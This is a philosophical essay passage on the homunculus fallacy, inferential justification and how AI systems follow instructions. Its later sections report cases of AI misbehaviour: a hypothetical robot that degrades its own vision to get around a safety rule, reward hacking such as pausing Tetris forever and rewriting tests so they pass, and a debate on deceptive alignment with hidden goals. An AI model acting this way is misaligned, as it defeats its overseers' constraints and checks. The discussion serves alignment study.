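I find the third participant's reply convincing, and it suggests a real difference between science and ethics. An engineer who rejects arithmetic will build bridges that fall down, which is usually not what the engineer wants, but a mind without the fuzzle dynamic may get everything it wants. One reader objected that any agents who live together, can hurt each other and have to share limited resources will need some kind of morality. The reply was that this holds only for agents of roughly equal power, because a much stronger one might do better by exploiting the rest. The gray man can't settle this dispute, since he would block an argument for arithmetic as easily as an argument against murder.

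### Blind but blameless

A dynamic can explain why a mind draws a conclusion without showing that the mind is entitled to draw it. Suppose a mind adds X whenever it believes Y and "if X then Y". It believes that if it is raining, the street is wet, so when it sees a wet street it concludes that it is raining, although a street cleaner may just have gone past. The buck stops as immediately in this mind as in one that uses modus ponens. Engel raises this problem for the Humean answer that people infer by habit, since a habit may explain what they do without showing that the habit is a good one.

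In his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning* (2003), Paul Boghossian asks what justifies a person in making an inference, besides its validity. Someone knows that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. They see from the calendar that it is the 20th and conclude that she is playing. The validity of the inference can't be all that justifies them. If x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2, it follows that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ (Fermat's last theorem), but a person who jumped to that conclusion with no idea of the proof wouldn't be justified.

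So perhaps the thinker also has to be able to tell that the inference is valid. Suppose they know that all inferences by modus ponens are valid. To apply this to the concert, they have to reason that if an inference has that form, it is valid, that this one has that form, and that it is therefore valid. But this reasoning also uses modus ponens, so they must already be entitled to use it. Boghossian concludes that some reasoning has to be "blind but blameless", meaning that people may rely on it without being able to know anything about its merits. Besson (2021) disagrees, arguing in *Carroll's Regress, Guidance and Explicit Representation* that the views Boghossian rejects don't lead to a regress of this kind.

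Boghossian argues that modus ponens is blameless because nobody can have the concept "if" without being willing to reason this way. People can't be at fault for not checking the inference first, because they couldn't have had the thoughts involved without already being willing to make it. But bad concepts can have inferences built into them too. To use the old slur "boche", a speaker has to be willing to infer that anyone German is boche and that anyone boche is cruel. Learning the word doesn't entitle the speaker to conclude that Germans are cruel.

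Boghossian replies that a good concept leaves open whether anything falls under it. Physicists can say that if some particle does what the theory describes, it is a neutrino, and a sceptic can understand them and still doubt that neutrinos exist. "Boche" leaves no room for such doubts. But nobody can hedge the concept "if" in this way, because the hedge starts with "if", so people who use modus ponens have no more cautious alternative.

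This is ingenious, but Williamson's reply challenges its assumption about what it takes to have a concept. Boghossian later wrote in *What is inference?* (2012) that a correct understanding of inference threatened to undermine this kind of account. Even if the account works, it shows only that we are blameless in using modus ponens, not that modus ponens leads from truths only to truths.

### Judging a brain with the same brain

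Yudkowsky gave his own answer in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, where he begins by asking why anyone should believe that the Sun will rise tomorrow. It always has, but this is a reason only if the future will be like the past. The simplest theory that fits the facts implies that it will, but then we need a reason to trust simple theories. They have worked well so far, but this too is a reason only for someone who already believes the future will be like the past.

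Observations can't settle the matter without some starting assumptions. Suppose the first nine balls drawn from an urn are three red and six white. If we began by assuming that every proportion of red was equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If we knew that the urn started with ten red and ten white balls, the chance is 7/11, because seven of the eleven balls left are red. Both estimates started at one half, and the same nine draws lowered one and raised the other. There could even be minds that expect whatever has happened often to become less likely. Yudkowsky writes that they would answer "Because it's never worked for us before!" if asked why they keep using a rule that always fails.

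Yudkowsky asks how well his ways of reasoning have worked, and how natural selection could have produced a brain that reasons fairly well. He accepts that he is using that same brain to answer, because he has nothing else to use. His justification is therefore circular, but every part of it, including its assumptions, remains open to criticism.

Yudkowsky's loop serves a different purpose from the homunculus, though the two can look alike. The homunculus was supposed to explain how people see, whereas the loop is meant for judging how far a brain deserves trust. How the brain reasons is a separate question, which scientists can answer in terms of neurons that don't reason.

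The loop can also lead people to unwelcome conclusions. They may review their own judgement, find that they are overconfident, correct for it, and then review it again. Yudkowsky points out that people who lose their faith are still believers when they begin to doubt it, for instance because they notice that nobody is answering their prayers. Putting another viewer behind the little man could never lead to such a discovery.

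Yudkowsky contrasts his loop with a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". If believing the sheet were a way to learn about helium, people could learn about the universe from their living rooms with the blinds drawn. Nothing connects the sheet to helium, whereas natural selection connected brains to the world they had to survive in.

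However, our evidence for natural selection depends on the kind of reasoning under review. The minds that expect the opposite of the past would also pass their own review, since they would take their constant failure as evidence that they will succeed next time. *Circular Reasoning*, an essay responding to Yudkowsky, argues that he mostly fails to find a structural difference between his loop and circular logic. It holds that circular arguments are valid and that we should criticize their premises. If someone believes in God because of the Bible, and in the Bible because God inspired it, we should dispute whether those claims are true. On this view, coherence can rule out some sets of beliefs, but it can't identify a single correct one.

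I think this is right about the loop as a justification. Yudkowsky nearly concedes it when he relies on common sense to distinguish reflective loops from circular logic, and when he says he aims to get as near to the truth as he can, not to persuade an ideal philosopher who assumes nothing.

The loop helps less with morality. A mind that reviews its moral beliefs may find that two of them conflict, or that one rests on a factual mistake. But if it uses what is fuzzle to judge whether to keep doing what is fuzzle, it will probably approve of itself. A mind that cares about something else and judges by that will probably approve of itself too.

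## The imagined agent inside an AI or a brain

The day after his post on the recursive buck, Yudkowsky described the same mistake in how people think about computers. *Ghosts in the Machine* takes its title from Ryle's phrase mocking the idea of a mind that sits inside the body and operates it. Yudkowsky thinks people picture programming an AI as giving instructions to a ghost, which looks them over and decides whether it likes them. He answers that "the program is the AI", so nothing in the machine reviews the program this way.

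He takes his examples from a website that collects stories about confused computer users. A college tutor found that students learning the language Pascal had put requests in their comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips. One comment read "Now I need you to put these letters on the screen". The student who wrote it couldn't see how else the computer would know what to do. Another student's program printed the total price of some apples and carrots before the lines that calculated it, so it always printed zeroes. The student thought the computer should notice the right order and rearrange the lines.

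A commenter replied that some programming languages do determine the order automatically. But they can do this only because somebody wrote software that tracks which values depend on which others, and that software doesn't understand shopping either.

For the same reason, nobody could build a chess program by typing "Make whatever chess moves you think are best" into a very fast processor. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, chose better moves than its programmers could have. Its moves could surprise them, but each one followed from their code and the position on the board, without a separate agent inside the program choosing it.

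### Who would delete the constraints?

Yudkowsky mainly argues against a worry he often heard about "Friendly AI", his name for AI that is reliably good for people. The worry is that an AI able to rewrite its own code will remove any constraints its makers put on it. Yudkowsky asks where that decision would come from. People who worry about this imagine a selfish agent with a conscience added, and they expect the agent to get rid of the conscience. But if the programmers never wrote a selfish agent, the machine has no selfish part to oppose the conscience. If the decision to delete it didn't come from the code at all, the AI would have to be the ultimate source of that decision.

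It's a good question, but the answer doesn't have to involve a ghost. Another commenter imagined a robot with the rule "if you see a human, don't exert big forces on it", and a planner that can adjust the robot's own vision. Someone asks the robot to push a heavy object, and a person is in the way. The planner searches for a series of actions that moves the object without breaking the rule, and finds one that begins by making the vision system worse at recognising people. The robot then injures the person, even though its rule hasn't changed.

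Yudkowsky's argument therefore refutes one reason for expecting an AI to escape its constraints, the belief that every AI is a free agent underneath. It does not show that the constraints will hold. That depends on whether the planner pursues what the rule was meant to protect or plans around the rule as it would any other obstacle.

### A machine that reads requests

In 2015 a writer on LessWrong objected that machine learning had made the argument outdated, since programmers were starting to build systems they didn't fully understand. Readers replied that a program that learns still does only what its code and data lead it to do. They were right, because not understanding how a system works is no evidence that there is a separate agent inside it.

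Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, are a harder test. A current model would write the program if the Pascal student gave it that comment, and people can ask a model for the best chess move and get one. The practical lesson of 2008, that you can't just tell the machine what to do, is out of date.

Yudkowsky also held that programmers would have to "see inside the mystery of chess-playing thoughts" before they could build something that has them. This view has dated too, because developers built language models that respond sensibly to English without first working out how anyone understands it.

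An explanation still has to cover how the machine handles a request, because even recognizing one is an ability that training has to produce. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, writes that a model that has only learned to continue text may not answer when someone asks for the largest island in Indonesia. Because the question looks like part of a quiz, the model may go on to ask who used the pen name Dr. Seuss, and then tell everyone to hand in their answer sheets. Developers have to train the model further before it reliably treats a question as something to answer.

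Byrnes argues that when a language model outputs something clever, it's mostly because a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with rough guesses about a difficult mathematical proof. Before training, the model's chance of producing the proof is 1 in 10⁵⁰. Learning to predict text raises it to 0.1%, training on ratings of its answers raises it to 1%, and rewards for answers that a computer can check raise it to 30%. On these figures, learning to predict text multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and the later training multiplies it by only 300, though that later gain is what makes the model useful.

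Byrnes is asking where the model got its ability to find proofs, and human writing is a real answer to that. His answer explains one black box (the model) by another (the people who wrote the text), so it would pass the buck if the question were how anyone or anything finds a proof. It doesn't explain how the model's internal calculations produce the proof, which is a separate question.

### The genie and the telephone

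Before language models, a common reply to Yudkowsky was that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand its instructions, and so would know that "maximize human pleasure" doesn't mean putting everyone on a drip of pleasure drugs. Rob Bensinger, who shares many of Yudkowsky's views, answered this in a 2013 essay about a genie who knows what you want but doesn't care. Suppose programmers tell an AI to become good as soon as it is clever enough to understand what they mean by "good". They have to code that instruction at the start, when "there's no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean" (quoted in Barnett, 2023, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*). The finished superintelligence might know what they meant, but it can't go back and write the code it started from.

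Barnett thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had made part of this problem look easier. He separated two tasks: specifying a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to care about that score. He argued that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to consider both tasks hard. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares had called the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey Mouse orders the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant. It could also tell good outcomes from bad ones when asked, so Barnett suggested that programmers might soon use a model's answers as the scoring function.

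Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of, and that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into the AI's preferences. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise. Other commenters on Barnett's post argued about what MIRI had expected of AI short of superintelligence, and one found a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to the claim that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. Barnett's side has the stronger argument on this narrower question.

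One exchange in the discussion bears directly on the recursive buck. A programmer can now write a line of code that queries GPT about what is good, which seems to capture human values in very little code. A sceptic pointed out that a program could just as briefly dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. Someone else replied that the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone lacks the background and thinks too slowly to check every decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system and follow its reasoning throughout.

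The two programs are equally bad explanations of moral judgement, since whoever or whatever answers can already judge, but they may be very different as engineering. A black box can be useful without explaining anything, as the driver's brakes are. In 2008 no machine could understand a request, so a programmer who couldn't explain that ability couldn't supply it either. Programmers can now supply it without explaining it, but they then have no way to tell when it will fail. Barnett says explicitly that he isn't claiming GPT-4 cares about human values.

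Byrnes expects the over-literal genie to return, because he predicts that a new kind of AI will replace language models and learn almost everything from rewards, without imitating human text. Programmers write these rewards in code, which the computer runs exactly as written. One program that played Tetris learned to pause the game forever so that it never lost. A system that earns rewards when its software passes tests may rewrite the tests so that anything passes. Neither case involves a misunderstanding, because nothing interprets the reward code. Byrnes's new kind of AI is a forecast, but he notes that early attempts to train language models with such rewards also had bugs that let the models succeed by lying and cheating.

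### An actress behind the mask

Someone who agrees that no ghost reads the program may still picture one behind a chatbot, playing the role of the helpful assistant. Byrnes complains that Yudkowsky himself often talks of "an actress behind the mask". People can expect a word and still decide whether to say it, but for a language model that has only learned to predict text, learning that a word comes next in some context is the same thing as acquiring a tendency to output it there. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky is picturing the model as if it worked like a person, with somebody inside who predicts the word and then chooses whether to say it.

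If the actress is supposed to explain how the assistant can hold a conversation, she is a homunculus, since she must be able to hold one herself. She could still exist, and she could have aims of her own. Saying that she has aims is a claim about how the model will behave, much as saying that a chooser sometimes overrides the rescuer's motives is a claim about how the rescuer will behave.

A cunning agent inside an AI would be hard to detect because it would behave well until it had something to gain by stopping. Alex Turner and Oliver Sourbut debated the evidence for such an agent in a December 2023 conversation, which they published as *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity* (2025). Turner accepted that GPT-4 could make plans and could deceive people when its instructions gave it a reason to, but he saw no sign of a hidden goal that stayed the same from one task to the next. When asked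 for a poem, such a model presumably just writes one, without scheming. Turner also pointed out that if a schemer looks exactly like an honest model, its good behaviour can't be strong evidence for scheming either.

Sourbut, whose slogan is "the model is not (necessarily) the agent", suggested something between an actress and no agent at all. To predict what people with plans will do, a model may have acquired general machinery for planning that has no fixed goal. The text in front of it supplies the goal, which is different for a swindler in a story than for an assistant. Further training might then favour one goal so heavily that the model comes close to having a permanent agent.

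This is a better kind of explanation than the actress, because the planning machinery doesn't supply its own goals and needn't be able to do everything the assistant does. The machinery is still a black box, since neither of them could say how it works. One participant in the debate over Barnett's post made the related point that most of GPT-4's capacity seems to go into producing coherent text, so any actress inside it must be quite simple. An actress that simple would no longer be a homunculus, though she might still be worth worrying about.

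Turner doubted that learning to predict text would give a model a fixed hidden goal, however large the model became. Sourbut thought that longer training to achieve results could produce more consistent goals. In 2025, Byrnes gave a reason this might happen, arguing that rewarding a model for succeeding, whatever method it uses, weakens the influence of the human writing it first learned to imitate.

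### Two grey squares

In 2021, the AI researcher Abram Demski was wondering what it would take for a language model to be honest about its experience, and found it hard to describe his own experience without a homunculus. His example is the checker shadow illusion, a picture of a chequered board with a cylinder casting a shadow across it. Square A is a dark square in the light, and square B is a light square in the shadow. They are exactly the same grey on the page, but A looks much darker.

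The usual explanation is that we don't see the real colours, because the brain corrects them for the lighting first. Demski has three complaints about this:

- It explains seeing by a little person who watches the corrected picture.
- Even with a little person, it gets the experience wrong. If the brain had removed the shadow from the picture, he wouldn't see a shadow, and he does.
- With effort, he can briefly get the two squares to look the same before they snap back, so the correction isn't simply what he is given to see.

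Demski adds that the homunculus, the imagined little person inside the brain, does capture something that a simple model of the brain as a single set of probabilities misses. Once you know about the illusion, you believe that the squares match even though they still look different, so it's natural to say "I know they're the same, but my brain insists they aren't". In the simple model, the brain could only be fooled, not fooled, or unsure. Demski concludes that people who reject the homunculus keep talking as if it existed because they have nothing to replace it with.

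A hypothetical device shows how much of this a mechanism can do. It measures the light coming from each square, estimates how much light falls on it, and divides the first by the second to estimate how pale the square is.

| Square | Light measured | Lighting estimate | Surface estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, outside the shadow | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| B, inside the shadow | 40 | 50 | 80% |

The device reports both that B is paler than A and that B is in shadow, because it keeps the lighting estimate. This answers the second complaint. If someone types in "A and B are the same grey on the page", the device can store and repeat the sentence, but its division still produces 40% and 80%. Two parts of the device then give conflicting results, and nobody inside it is watching either of them. We would have to give the device a way to compare the raw measurements, which its reports normally leave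 out, to reproduce Demski's brief success in making the squares match.

A reader of Demski's post suggested that brains work along these lines. In this account, the parts that handle speech and planning query the visual system, which can readily return information about surfaces but not about raw light. But Demski's standard is higher. He wanted a way of talking about experience that works across many cases, and he warned that a model of introspection wouldn't be enough by itself.

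Demski's own partial answer concerns the common claim that we never observe a falling glass, only the light that reaches our eyes. This claim puts a boundary at the retina and, in effect, an observer behind it. But the optic nerve compresses the retina's signal, and the visual cortex processes it again, so the same reasoning would keep moving the boundary further inward. Demski proposes not to take even the first step, and to say that there really is a glass and we really observe it.

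Accepting this answer means giving up the idea that some inner layer of experience is complete and can't be mistaken. We can observe the glass without noticing every scratch on it, and sometimes what we take for a glass is an illusion. Giving up that idea seems reasonable. The answer removes the inner screen, but it doesn't explain how the brain observes anything, and it keeps the "I" who disagrees with "my brain" about the squares.

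### Getting out of bed

In a series of posts about how people picture their own minds, Byrnes offers a theory of where that "I" comes from. The brain learns simplified models of whatever it encounters, including its own activity. To explain why some thoughts lead to plans and actions, it forms a concept that Byrnes calls the Active Self, an inner thing that wants and decides. In the brain's model, the Active Self's wants have no earlier cause. Byrnes thinks that nothing in the brain matches this concept, but that it persists because it predicts behaviour fairly well.

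Byrnes replaces the imagined agent with positive or negative scores that the brain gives to thoughts, which he calls valence. Thoughts with positive valence tend to stay in mind and start a search for ways to carry them out. Suppose someone is lying in bed and has a train to catch. The thought of the soft pillow has positive valence, and so does the thought "I'm getting up". People describe this as wanting to get up and fighting an urge to stay, but Byrnes sees two thoughts of the same basic kind, each starting its own search.

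He then explains why the "self" always seems to favor getting up. Elaborate plans, such as promising oneself a coffee at the station, usually involve thinking about oneself. An equally elaborate plan for staying in bed would bring up the thought "I'm the sort of person who lies here and misses trains", which has negative valence and stops the search. Urges therefore get short, simple plans, like the few quick steps someone trying to quit smoking takes to get a cigarette. Since long and clever planning nearly always comes with an approving thought about oneself, people conclude that the self did the planning.

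In Byrnes's theory, the chooser is part of the brain's model of itself, and the model doesn't need an inner audience to read and believe it. If it did, the theory would gain little by removing the inner chooser. The concept of a self affects thinking in the same way as the concept of a traffic jam. If the idea of driving to the beach brings a traffic jam to mind, the trip becomes less appealing, and nobody has to look at the idea of the jam. Likewise, the thought of oneself missing the train changes which thoughts come next and how the brain scores them.

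Thinking of the coffee takes some intelligence, and Byrnes's account leaves this search, which he calls "brainstorming", mostly a black box. It does less than the chooser did, because the scores supply its goal and the search doesn't include working out what is worth wanting. Yudkowsky's route-finding program shows that a machine can carry out a simple search of this kind. But Byrnes has discharged the chooser, in Dennett's sense, only to the extent that someone can also discharge the searches people make in bed.

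One reader objected that inner choosers were the easy part, and that a theory of what enters awareness hadn't begun to explain why people say they see a continuous, detailed image. Byrnes replied that people have less of an image than they think. Vision is poor in detail and colour away from the centre, and people can miss large changes in a scene. Whatever they turn to becomes detailed as they turn to it, so the whole scene seems detailed, just as a refrigerator light seems to be always on. This could explain why people report a complete inner picture without having one. Byrnes says he is still confused about why there is any experience at all, and he suspects that no experiment could settle the question.
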